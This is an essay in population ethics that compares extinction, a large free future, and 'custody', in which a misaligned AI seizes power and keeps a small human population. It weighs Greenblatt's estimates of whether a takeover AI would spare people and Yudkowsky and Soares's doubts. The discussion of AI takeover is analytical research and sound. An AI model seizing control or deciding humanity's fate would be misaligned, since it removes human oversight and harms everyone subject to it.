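# How average, variable-value and critical-level views rank a small human population kept by an AI against extinction

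## Humans kept alive by an AI: the outcomes being compared

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The gravest worry is that one such system, or several together, might take control of the world and that humanity would die out as a result. But an AI that held all the power might instead keep a modest number of people alive, perhaps even in comfort. We call this outcome custody. People in custody would have no say over the wider future, and there would be far fewer of them than could have lived had humanity stayed in charge.

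Whether custody is nearly as bad as extinction or much better depends on how one compares populations of different sizes, and philosophers have several incompatible theories about that. The figures that follow illustrate how the theories differ and are not forecasts.

| Outcome | People alive at a time | Duration | Lives added | Welfare of each life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | none | none | 0 | none |
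| Custody | 10 million | 1 million years | 10^11 | 2 |
| Large free future | 10 billion | 1 billion years | 10^17 | 2 |

Every life lasts a century. All three outcomes also include 10^11 past and present people, whose lives have welfare 1. The figure of 10^17 for a free future lies between other estimates. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people (5 × 10^14) would still be born if humanity lasted ten million years at a constant size, while writers who imagine people running as software on enormous computers estimate 10^58 or more.

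Some of these choices favor custody or simplify it. The example assumes that people in custody live as well as free people, so those two outcomes differ only in the number of people. It also gives people alive at the takeover the same welfare in every outcome, although extinction would cut about eight billion lives short. If each of those people lost half of a lifetime's welfare, the average over everyone who has lived so far would drop from 1 to 0.96, a small change compared with the other differences in the example. Finally, the example gives no weight to the AI's own mind, if it has one. This omission could matter because Nick Bostrom has defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and on that definition a conquering AI might itself be humanity's continuation.

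### Ranking outcomes that contain different people

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and sometimes by how much. It is not a theory of what anyone ought to do, but as Greaves (2017) points out in *Population axiology*, even people who think that rights limit the pursuit of good results need some view about which results are good. The outcomes here are whole histories, so a population is everyone who ever lives, not just the people alive on some date. Each person has a welfare level, a number for how good their whole life is for them. Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Differences between levels are also meaningful, so a life at 2 is better than a life at 1 by the same amount that a life at 1 is better than a life at zero.

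Greaves also notes that the field sets aside values other than welfare by assuming that they are equal in the outcomes being compared. That assumption is hard to maintain for custody, because people in custody have less self-government than a free people. Under the theories discussed here, this loss matters only to the extent that it makes people's lives go worse. Anyone who thinks freedom matters beyond its effect on welfare will rate custody lower, relative to a free future, than these theories do.

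Impersonal views rank outcomes by how many lives they contain and how good those lives are, regardless of who lives them. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) survey the main ones in *Population Ethics*. The total view ranks outcomes by total welfare, and the average view ranks them by welfare per person. Variable-value views give each additional life less value, so they behave like the total view when a population is small and more like the average view as it grows. On critical-level views, adding a life improves an outcome by the amount its welfare exceeds a fixed threshold, and adding a life below the threshold makes the outcome worse.

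In the example, all of these views rank custody above extinction, except critical-level views whose threshold is 2 or higher. They differ more in how far above extinction they place it, which can be measured on a scale with extinction at 0 and the large free future at 1. On the total view, custody adds 2 × 10^11 units of welfare and the free future a million times as much, so custody is barely distinguishable from extinction. On the average view, welfare across all of history averages 1 after extinction, 1.5 with custody and just under 2 with the free future, so custody saves about half of what was at stake. Custody's place on the scale depends on how soon extra lives begin to lose their weight for variable-value views, and on where the threshold lies for critical-level views.

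### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view is the simplest of the four, and the usual reason for rejecting it is the Repugnant Conclusion, an implication that Derek Parfit made famous. Chappell and colleagues start from a world A of 100 people at welfare 10 and a world B of 200 people at welfare 5. Both contain 1,000 units of welfare, so the total view makes them equally good. A world Z of 11,000 people at welfare 0.1, whose lives are only just worth living, contains 1,100 units, so on the total view it is better than A. The view implies that however many people there are in the happy world, and however happy they are, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

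Comparing custody with a free future can lead to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that the free future goes badly, and that its 10^17 people, spread over a billion years, live at welfare 0.000003 instead of 2. Their welfare totals 3 × 10^11 units, while that of the people in custody, at welfare 2, totals 2 × 10^11. On the total view, the free future would then be better because its total is larger, regardless of any value in freedom itself. This would hold even though its people have lives hardly worth living, while the much smaller number in the AI's care live well.

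The average, variable-value and critical-level views each block the inference that world Z is better than world A. On the average view, A scores 10 and Z scores 0.1. A variable-value view limits the total value of lives at 0.1, however many there are. A critical-level view with a threshold above 0.1 counts each of the 11,000 lives in Z as a loss.

The Repugnant Conclusion does not by itself refute the total view, however, because one can reach it without assuming that view. Suppose again that there are 100 people at welfare 10, and that another 100 are added at welfare 8 without affecting the first 100. It is hard to see how adding people who are glad to be alive could make things worse. A world in which all 200 people are at 9.5 has more total welfare than this mixed world, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better. It would follow that 200 people at 9.5 are better than the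 original 100 at 10, at least if any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better than the other. Repeating the two steps enough times leads to world Z. Parfit called this the mere addition paradox.

Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, find it surprisingly difficult to construct a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without implying something else very counterintuitive, and they hold that the problem is not confined to total utilitarians. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, also stress that formal proofs show that avoiding it has drawbacks. Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the conclusion because they think that human intuition is untrustworthy about very large numbers and that a life barely worth living is still worth living. Greaves says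 that choosing a population axiology comes down to "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up".

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe the average view as often discussed but rarely endorsed, though they count Garrett Hardin and the economist John Harsanyi among its defenders. The comparison includes it partly because variable-value views, which have fewer obvious defects in small populations, come close to it in large ones.

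### Disagreement about whether extinction is bad

The argument so far assumes that the lives extinction prevents can be part of what makes it bad. Many philosophers deny this. They hold an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and the lives cut short as humanity dies out. On this view, if everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would vanish and nothing bad would have happened. Chappell and colleagues quote Jan Narveson's summary of the underlying thought: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". For someone who holds such a view, custody is better than extinction only because the people alive at the takeover fare better, and the 10^11 lives that come afterwards add nothing to its value.

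On a further-loss view, extinction is bad both because people die and because humanity no longer exists afterwards. Parfit held that the difference between the death of 99% of humanity and the death of all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and the death of 99%. The total view supports him, since the last 1% could have had an immense number of descendants. But the further loss need not depend on numbers. Samuel Scheffler has emphasised that many things people value, such as friendship, music and jokes, would disappear with the human race. A population of ten million can keep most of these going, so we can say that keeping humans alive in custody preserves much of what extinction would destroy without calculating average welfare.

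Pro-extinctionists think that a world without people would be better than one with them. David Benatar, the best known of them, argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Most pro-extinctionists, including Benatar, condemn killing people to bring about extinction. They could condemn the AI's takeover and still think that a world where it keeps a human population for a million years is worse than one without people.

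Impersonal views do not all fall into one of these camps. The total view is a further-loss view whenever future lives would be good on balance. In the example, a critical-level view with a threshold of 3 agrees with the pro-extinctionists about both custody and the free future, but for a different reason. On this view, lives at welfare 2 are still good for the people who live them.

### Whether an AI would keep people, and how they would live

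This comparison would matter little if custody could not happen. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that it well might. The premise is that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to spare anyone would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would delay the AI's expansion probably by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, or software copies of their brains, might reduce those resources by a trillionth. A very slight motive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare people.

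A small motive to keep humans alive might come from the AI's own preferences, or from trade with other powerful beings who care about human survival and would offer the AI something in return. These could be aliens it meets, or agents it can never contact but whose side of a bargain it can predict (acausal trade). Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%, because the AI could be impatient, rival AIs could be locked in an industrial race, or very large agents tend to neglect very small priorities. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that small motives exist and suffice. The AI might still kill people to win or hold power, or because it wants to. Taking all this into account, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would carry a 25% chance of human extinction and kill about half of the people alive at the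 time. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so these percentages deserve little confidence.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI might not keep humans alive even if doing so took few resources, because a slight preference does not amount to a slight share of the budget. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit money on apples. Likewise, the commenter argued, a billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy, and an AI choosing between the Earth and a galaxy will take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a tiny fraction of one's resources however rich one becomes, and that people show it, since even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.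 The disagreement seems to be about whether an AI would care in this way. An AI that did could easily act on it, but the small share of resources required is not evidence that an AI would have such a motive, and humans are a single example. Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to give up one ten-billionth of its resources at about 35%, and relied more on trade as a reason to expect human survival.

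Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would develop a preference for human freedom. Even if one did, they argue, preferences interfere with one another, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, much as a kindly conservationist might want to remove parasites from nature. It might govern people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. Or it might digitise everyone and leave them alone in a simulation, where the first person to master the controls becomes a permanent dictator. These scenarios are not predictions, but illustrations of how many different motives could count as "caring a little about humans", few of which would give people lives they would want.

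*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes nearly the opposite position on quality, arguing that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity at all would have no reason not to do it as well as its allotted resources permit. That follows if the AI wants humanity to do well by humanity's own standards. But Yudkowsky and Soares dispute whether it would want precisely that rather than something similar, and an AI's skill in carrying out a motive does not determine what the motive is. Needing few resources to keep people well does not guarantee good conditions either, since Greenblatt allows that a barely motivated AI might wreck the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares add that confining even happy humans to a "terrarium" would be a "cosmic-scale tragedy", given what humanity could have done with the stars. The total and average views disagree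 on that claim about value.

Any formula for the value of custody needs two inputs from this dispute, how many people the AI keeps over all time and how well they live, and nobody knows either. Estimates of the chance of extinction do not show how many people would be kept. Greenblatt counts only extinction within 300 years of the takeover, which leaves open how long custody would last after that. Ten million people kept for 300 years make just 3 × 10^7 lives, over three thousand times fewer than in the example. At welfare 2, they would raise the average over all of history from 1 to about 1.0003. The same ten million kept for a billion years make 10^14 lives. An AI that stores everyone as paused uploads, in case it can sell them later, adds no lives unless it runs them. The range of possible welfare is at least as wide, and it extends below zero. If the AI kept people in lives that were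 bad for them, even the total view would rank custody below extinction, and the outcome would be worse the more people the AI kept.

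## Placing custody on a scale from extinction to a large free future

People can agree that custody is better than extinction and still disagree, by a factor of hundreds of thousands, about how close it comes in value to a large free future. Tarsney and Thomas describe a similar disagreement on a smaller scale in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Ten billion people live at welfare 1, and someone can either raise them all to welfare 2 or create new people at welfare 1.5. On both the total and the average view, creating the new people is better than doing nothing. On the total view, it is also better than raising everyone to 2 if there are more than about 6.7 billion new people. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because the average stays below 1.5 however many people are added.

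### The relative score

The relative score measures how much of the distance from extinction to the free future custody covers:

relative score = (value of custody − value of extinction) / (value of the free future − value of extinction)

The scale puts extinction at 0 and the free future at 1. Provided that the free future is better than extinction, custody scores below 0 if it is worse than extinction and above 1 if it is better than the free future.

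The formula uses differences because ratios of whole values can mislead, since they depend on how many people lived in the past. In the example, total welfare across history is 10^11 after extinction and 3 × 10^11 with custody, a ratio of 3. The figure of 10^11 is realistic, since according to the notes to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, people alive today are 7% of everyone who has ever lived, which makes about 1.1 × 10^11 people in all. If 10^12 people had lived instead, at welfare 1, the ratio would be only 1.2, though custody would still add the same 2 × 10^11 units. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, likewise defines the value of humanity's future as a difference, namely the value that an immediate, painless extinction would destroy. One can therefore talk about fractions of it without deciding where the zero of value lies.

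The scale is adapted from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), which also puts extinction at 0 but puts 1 at a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The large free future is a much lower standard, at least on the total view. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect, so on views that value resources in proportion to their quantity, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is feasible. If the large free future, with ten billion people living for a billion years, is worth no more than that society, custody scores at most 5 × 10^-17 on their scale, compared with one in a million on the scale used here.

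### What a score means in gambles

A score of 0.5 means that custody for certain is as good as an even chance of the free future or extinction. If custody scores 0.1, it is as good as a 10% chance of the free future and a 90% chance of extinction. We can find a view's score for custody by starting with a gamble that is almost sure to bring the free future and lowering that chance until the gamble is no better than custody.

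This method assumes that the view ranks gambles as well as outcomes, and that its ranking meets four conditions, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if one gamble is better than another, and that one is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- Continuity: if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
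- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.

Under these conditions, if we set extinction at 0 and the large free future at 1, a view's ranking of gambles determines the score of every other outcome.

Placing custody on the scale requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, as well as a ranking. Suppose one person measures value by total welfare and another by its logarithm. They rank all outcomes the same way, but the first gives custody a score of one in a million and the second gives it about 0.076, because custody triples history's total welfare and the free future multiplies it by two million. Tarsney and Thomas call it natural, though not obligatory, to treat a view's usual formula as such a measure. Scores from those formulas apply to gambles only for someone who ranks gambles by expected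 value, the probability-weighted average of the possible values. Other rules for gambles can give different answers.

A score also does not determine which gamble people should take. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a view can satisfy all four conditions without implying that people should always choose the best outcome. Someone could think a gamble on the free future is better than custody and still think it wrong to stake everyone's life on it.

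### The total view's verdict

In the example, custody adds 10^11 lives at welfare 2 and the free future adds 10^17, so on the total view:

relative score = (2 × 10^11) / (2 × 10^17) = 10^-6, or one in a million

Custody has a thousandth as many people at a time as the free future and lasts a thousandth as long. So on the total view, guaranteed custody is about as good as a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of the free future and extinction otherwise.

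Custody still scores close to zero under more generous assumptions. If extinction also deprives each of the eight billion people alive of half a lifetime's welfare, and custody spares them that loss, the score rises from 1 to 1.02 in a million. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, a tenth of today's population, lasting a million years, would live 7.75 × 10^14 years in total. If an AI kept a population of that size for that long, and each person lived a century at welfare 2, the score would still be only about 8 in 100,000. Better lives could in principle make up for small numbers, but people in the original example would need a welfare level of a million for custody to score 0.5.

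Custody is worth a great deal on the total view, despite its tiny score. The lives in custody add 2 × 10^11 units of welfare, fifty times what eight billion people would lose if extinction deprived each of them of half a lifetime's welfare. Someone who accepts the total view should think that custody is enormously better than extinction, but almost as far short of the free future as extinction is.

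How small the score is depends mainly on how large a free future would be. The example's 10^17 lives match the numbers in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, which assumes at least ten billion lives per century until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives one smaller estimate and two far larger ones. He states the larger two in years of life, at least 10^34 years for biological humans in the accessible universe and at least 10^54 for minds running on computers. With a century to each life and welfare still at 2, the total view gives these scores:

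| Free future | Lives added | Custody's relative score |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 10^-5 |
| Ten billion people for a billion years (the example) | 10^17 | 10^-6 |
| Biological humans throughout the accessible universe (Bostrom) | 10^32 | 10^-21 |
| Human minds running on computers (Bostrom) | 10^52 | 10^-41 |

With the largest of these futures at stake, custody for certain would be worse than a gamble on 136 heads in a row.

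A huge future can have this effect even if it is unlikely. If a free future had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing 10^32 lives, the expected number would be at least 10^29, and custody's score would be at most 10^-18. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates the expected number of future lives at around 10^30, mostly because humanity might spread through space and live in digital form. Even on very pessimistic assumptions about such scenarios, the estimate is about 10^28. The example's free future is therefore modest, and custody scores higher in it than it would against these estimates.

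Custody's score also depends on the level of welfare in the free future. Custody would score two thirds if that level were 0.000003, as in the example that illustrated the Repugnant Conclusion. It would score 2 if the level were 0.000001, so the free future would be worse than custody.

Many people will find it hard to believe that a secure million years for ten million happy people is no better than a one-in-a-million gamble. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) report a similar intuition about a far better outcome, with a hundred billion free and happy people alive at any time. By common-sense standards, they write, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than having that outcome for certain. One way to respect the intuition is to put an upper limit on how much value humanity can add. But the intuition is about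 a gamble, so it counts against the total view only if gambles are ranked by expected value. Someone could accept the total view's ranking of outcomes and rank gambles in some other way.

### Custody as an existential catastrophe

MacAskill and Assadi use something close to custody to show that an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. They imagine a misaligned superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. They stipulate the low value rather than infer it from how few people the AI keeps. On the total view, custody in the example fits their description because it scores one in a million, which is near zero. If custody scores about a half on another view, then keeping people alive preserves much of the value at stake, and the comparison with pandas no longer applies.

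Whether custody counts as an existential catastrophe can therefore depend on the axiology. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The fraction lost through custody is 1 minus its relative score, so the loss is 99.9999% on the total view. Greaves also considers a stricter standard, which requires the event to be about as bad as premature extinction or worse. Custody with a score of 0.5 would lose half of the future's value, which is arguably a large fraction, but it would not be nearly as bad as extinction.

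Under Bostrom's classification, custody is a catastrophe. It is either "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches the highest feasible level of technology, or "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches that level but in a dismal and irreversible way. Which one it is depends on whether the AI's achievements count as humanity's own. Bostrom considers both comparable in seriousness to extinction. But he assumes, for simplicity, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and average and variable-value views reject that assumption.

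Whether custody counts as an existential catastrophe matters because Bostrom proposes, as a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If custody is such a catastrophe, replacing extinction with custody counts for nothing under the rule. On the total view, this omission is very small, because moving ten percentage points of probability from extinction to custody would be worth only as much as moving a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point from extinction to the free future. If custody scores 0.5, however, the same change is worth as much as moving five percentage points to the free future, so the omission is important. MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok partly because they doubt that possible futures divide neatly into near-worthless and near-best ones.

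### Limits of the scale

Each score belongs to a single view, so averaging scores across views is risky. Someone who gives equal credence to the total view and a view that scores custody at 0.5 might settle on about 0.25, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and the free future matters equally on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this method implausible because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the method would then have had to give the total view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices whose effects had not changed. Similarly, learning that a free future could hold 10^32 people instead of 10^17 would cut the total view's influence on a choice between custody and extinction by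 a factor of 10^15, although neither outcome had changed.

Some views cannot compare custody with a gamble between the free future and extinction. No probability then makes the two equally good, so custody has no single score. Tarsney and Thomas note that a set of value formulas can often represent such a view, with one outcome better than another only when every formula agrees. If every formula ranks the free future above extinction, each formula gives custody a score, and the wider the range of scores, the more the view leaves unsettled.

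The scale also fails if the free future is no better than extinction. If the two are equally good, the formula divides by zero. If the free future is worse, the formula can give a positive score to an outcome that is worse than extinction. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 3, each life at welfare 2 makes the outcome worse by 1, so custody adds −10^11 and the free future −10^17. Dividing the first by the second gives one in a million, the same result as on the total view, even though both outcomes are now worse than extinction. Greaves lists other reasons why someone might not think extinction is bad, including the harm that humans do to other species and a very strong priority for reducing suffering. For anyone who holds such a view, comparing custody with extinction directly is clearer.

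Extinction also needs a value before it can serve as the zero point on the scale. Tarsney and Thomas set aside worlds that contain nobody because some views, including the average view, do not assign them a value. Extinction avoids this problem in the example only because 10^11 people have already lived. If only lives that begin after the takeover counted, extinction would leave no lives to average, and custody would have no relative score on the average view.

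## The average view: judging by mean welfare

The average view ranks outcomes by the mean welfare of the people in them. If an outcome contains n lives, at welfare levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, then:

value = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

An extra life improves the outcome if its welfare is above the existing mean and makes the outcome worse if below, even if that life is good for the person who lives it.

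Each number in the sum covers a whole life, which helps answer the common complaint that the average view favours killing people who are less happy than average. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, lists Robert Nozick and Peter Singer among those who have made this complaint, and shows that it applies only to some versions of the view. He imagines a very happy world where nearly everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one man only 900. The man's death raises every later average if a theory averages over the people alive at each moment, but it lowers the mean if the theory averages whole lives, because his life still counts and now contains less happiness. An AI that averaged whole lives would have no reason to kill the less happy people in its care, though it might stop them having children who would live below the average.

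*The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) explains why averages attract people. A very large total could mean that everyone is flourishing, or only that a great many people have lives barely worth living. If the mean is very high, many people must have excellent lives. Grill adds that the number of future people seems unimportant to many, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues. Ten million people might well be enough, so someone with this intuition will probably find the total view's score of one in a million for custody far too low.

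Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, mentions another attraction before attacking the view. Suppose a selfish person must choose between outcomes without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being each inhabitant. Their expected welfare in an outcome is its mean welfare, so they will choose the outcome with the highest mean. But this person is certain to exist whatever they choose. If they might instead never exist, they would also care how many people an outcome contains, and the argument would favour the total view. Grill singles out Pressman, in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, among the average view's few defenders.

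### Averaging future lives alone

The three outcomes differ only in their future lives, which may be a reason to average only those. Custody and the large free future then both have a mean of 2, but extinction has no mean because it has no future lives.

One could give an empty future the value 0. Hurka similarly treats the average happiness at a moment with nobody alive as 0, and Grill finds it natural to count long empty periods as neutral. Custody then scores 1, the same as the free future, and is better than any gamble that risks extinction to gain the free future. The number of people the AI keeps makes no difference, so a single person living for a century at welfare 2 would also score 1, and a single person at 2.1 would score 1.05. *Population Ethics* objects more generally that the average view prefers a world with one extremely happy person to a world with ten billion people who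 are very slightly less happy.

Assigning 0 to an empty future is also hard to justify. Such a future contains no lives, not even neutral ones, and the formula gives no reason to choose 0 over 1. The choice hardly matters in the example, because custody and the free future have the same mean, so custody scores 1 whenever an empty future is worth less than 2. It would matter if people in custody had lower welfare. If their mean welfare were 1, custody would score 0.5 if an empty future were worth 0, but would be no better than extinction if an empty future were worth 1.

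Alternatively, one could hold that an empty future is not comparable with a populated one. Custody would then be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor equally good, and would have no score. But a future in which the AI tormented everyone it kept would also be no worse than extinction, which makes this view of little use for thinking about extinction.

The remaining option is to include earlier lives, which exist whatever the AI does, so there is a large population to average even if humanity goes extinct. This is the usual form of the view. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, divides a world's total welfare by the number of people who ever exist in it. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, likewise compares whole possible worlds that share the actual past and differ in whether humanity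 survives.

### Averaging all of human history

The past contributes 10^11 lives at welfare 1, so the mean after extinction is 1. Custody doubles the number of lives and raises the mean to 1.5:

(10^11 × 1 + 10^11 × 2) / (2 × 10^11) = 1.5

In the free future, past people are only about a millionth of everyone who ever lives, and the mean is 1.999999. Custody's score is therefore:

relative score = (1.5 − 1) / (1.999999 − 1) ≈ 0.5

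That is half a million times its score on the total view. The score comes out near a half because the example has equal numbers of people in custody and in the past. When people in custody live as well as free people, and the free future is far larger than the past, the score is roughly the proportion of all human lives that are lived in custody:

relative score ≈ kept lives / (past lives + kept lives)

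The table shows what happens if the AI keeps ten million people at a time, at welfare 2, for longer or shorter than a million years.

| Length of custody | Lives added | Mean over all history | Score on the average view | Score on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 3 × 10^7 | 1.0003 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10^-10 |
| 1,000 years | 10^8 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 10^-9 |
| 100,000 years | 10^10 | 1.09 | 0.09 | 10^-7 |
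| 1 million years | 10^11 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10^-6 |
| 10 million years | 10^12 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 10^-5 |
| 1 billion years | 10^14 | 1.999 | 0.999 | 10^-3 |

On the average view, custody is a good substitute for freedom only if it lasts long enough. A thousand years of custody is hardly better than extinction, because adding a hundred million good lives to a hundred billion barely changes the average. Ten million years of custody achieves nine tenths of what the free future would. Extending it to a billion years creates a hundred times as many lives but raises the score by only 0.09.

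The size of the free future barely affects custody's score. If the free future contained 10^32 lives instead of 10^17, its mean would still be just under 2 and custody would still score 0.5, whereas on the total view the score would drop to 10^-21. As Tarsney and Thomas point out, an astronomical number of extra people need not make a large difference in value on theories that do not add up separate contributions from each life. The size of the past matters much more. With 10^12 past people instead of 10^11, a million years of custody would score only 0.09, and including animals among past lives could reduce the score much further.

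In the main example, the average welfare of past people doesn't affect the score as long as it is lower than that of the people who follow them. If the past average were 1.5 instead of 1, custody would raise the mean by 0.25 and the free future would raise it by about 0.5, which is the same ratio. Past welfare matters if people in custody live worse than free people. If people in custody have a welfare of 1.5 and free people have a welfare of 2, custody scores 0.25 when the past average is 1, about 0.38 when it is 0, and 0 when it is 1.5.

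Including the past also makes the objection about a single happy person much weaker. One survivor at welfare 2 would score about 10^-11, and would need a welfare level of around 50 billion to score 0.5. But a similar problem remains for larger populations. If the 10^11 people in custody lived at welfare 3, the mean over all history would be 2, just above the free future's 1.999999. The average view would then rank custody first, although the free future would contain a million times as many additional lives at welfare 2.

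These calculations leave out the welfare that people alive at the takeover would lose through extinction, which could lower the mean by 0.04. If custody and the free future both spared them this loss, the score for a million years of custody would rise from 0.50 to 0.52. When custody is short, most of its score would come from sparing these people. A thousand years, for example, would score about 0.04 instead of 0.001.

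### Good lives that lower the mean

Suppose the AI keeps 10^11 people at welfare 0.8. Their lives are worth living, and nobody else is worse off because they exist. But they lower the mean over all history from 1 to 0.9, so the average view ranks custody below extinction. Against a free future at welfare 2, custody scores −0.1. If free people also lived at 0.8, the free future would rank even lower than custody, because 10^17 such lives would bring the mean down to almost exactly 0.8.

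Hurka gives a more extreme example. In it, every human life so far has contained 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best lives today contain 1,000. Then the climate changes, and the loss of winter means that every future life will contain only 90,000 units. On the average view, it would be better for humanity to die out than for people to live these lives, even though each would be ninety times as happy as the best lives today. Hurka considers this a powerful objection, and it is hard to see how a defender of the view could avoid the implication while still averaging over all of history.

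The opposite problem arises if the past was bad. With a past average of −2, an AI that kept 10^11 people at −1 would raise the mean to −1.5. The average view would rank this above extinction, although every life in custody would be bad for the person living it. Parfit described a similar case, in which most people have terrible lives and their children would suffer slightly less. Mogensen reports that most population ethicists find the implication extremely implausible.

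Other people's intuitions are less clear. When Mogensen and colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete examples of populations, they tended to approve of adding people with negative welfare if this raised the average, even if the new lives were close to the worst suffering imaginable. When asked about such additions in the abstract, they gave a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), slightly below the neutral point of 4. Defenders of the average view can cite the first result. But people may use averages only because they are a convenient way to compare two described populations, and the second result suggests that they do not fully accept what the average view implies.

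### Adam and Eve

The average view also has trouble when very few people have lived. Sider puts numbers to a case of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and each will have a lifetime welfare of 100 whatever they do. They can create a hundred more people, each with a welfare of 99. Doing so would lower the mean from 100 to about 99.02, so the average view ranks the world with 102 people below the world with two. Sider objects that it would surely not be wrong to create these people merely because their lives would be slightly below average. He adds that the number of lives seems to have some value, especially when it is so low.

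Someone who accepts the average view can reply that Adam and Eve would do nothing wrong, because an axiology does not by itself determine what people may do. That answers the charge of wrongdoing, but the average view still implies that, if nobody else ever lives, it is better for humanity to end with Adam and Eve than to continue with a hundred people who are almost as happy.

Another possible reply is that the case is too unlike the real world, where about a hundred billion people have already lived. *Population Ethics* quotes Greaves's suggestion that adding a person at a given positive welfare level seems more worthwhile if only ten others will ever live than if there are already 100 billion. So perhaps the number of lives matters in Eden but no longer does now. But this would concede that the average view is wrong about small populations, and Hurka's case shows that the view's implications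 can be just as hard to accept in large ones. In the main example, 10^11 people in custody at welfare 0.99 would lower the mean to 0.995, so the average view would rank custody below extinction.

Grill offers a more direct defence. He suggests that one more future life at an unexceptional good level may have no value, although it is valuable that future generations live well. This explains why a generation of ten billion need not be better than an equally happy generation of ten million, but not why having no later generation could be better than having a happy one. Grill wants humanity's survival to count, so he replaces the single average over history with a sum of averages from successive periods.

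### The hermit and the ancient Egyptians

Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, regards the objections to the average view as fatal. One of his arguments, as Sider presents it, concerns an utter hermit, whose life is worth living and who never interacts with anyone. On the average view, whether creating the hermit makes the world better or worse depends on the ancient Egyptians. He lowers the mean if there were very many of them and they lived much better than he does, but raises it if many of them had extremely bad lives. Sider finds this absurd. Parfit had made the same point in a line that Grill quotes: "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

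The same objection applies to custody. Custody at welfare 0.8 ranks below extinction if past people averaged 1. If historians discovered that the past average was 0.7, custody would raise the mean to 0.75 and rank above extinction, even though the people in custody would live exactly the same lives.

Grill accepts part of the objection. He finds it implausible that the value of benefiting an existing person depends on how many other people there are, but he finds this less implausible for people who do not exist yet. Suppose someone sets up a trust fund for a descendant who will be born in 2207, then learns that the population that year will be twice as large as expected. Grill does not find it strange to say that the benefit is now worth half as much. His reply is relevant here because most of the people who would live in custody do not exist yet.

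Grill's example is not enough to defend an average over all of history, however. The extra people in it live at the same time as the descendant, whereas the hermit has no connection with the Egyptians, and Grill agrees that it is incredible for such distant lives to affect the value of a life today. Averaging within periods excludes the Egyptians, but Tarsney, Geruso and Spears respond in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that other irrelevant lives would still affect the result.

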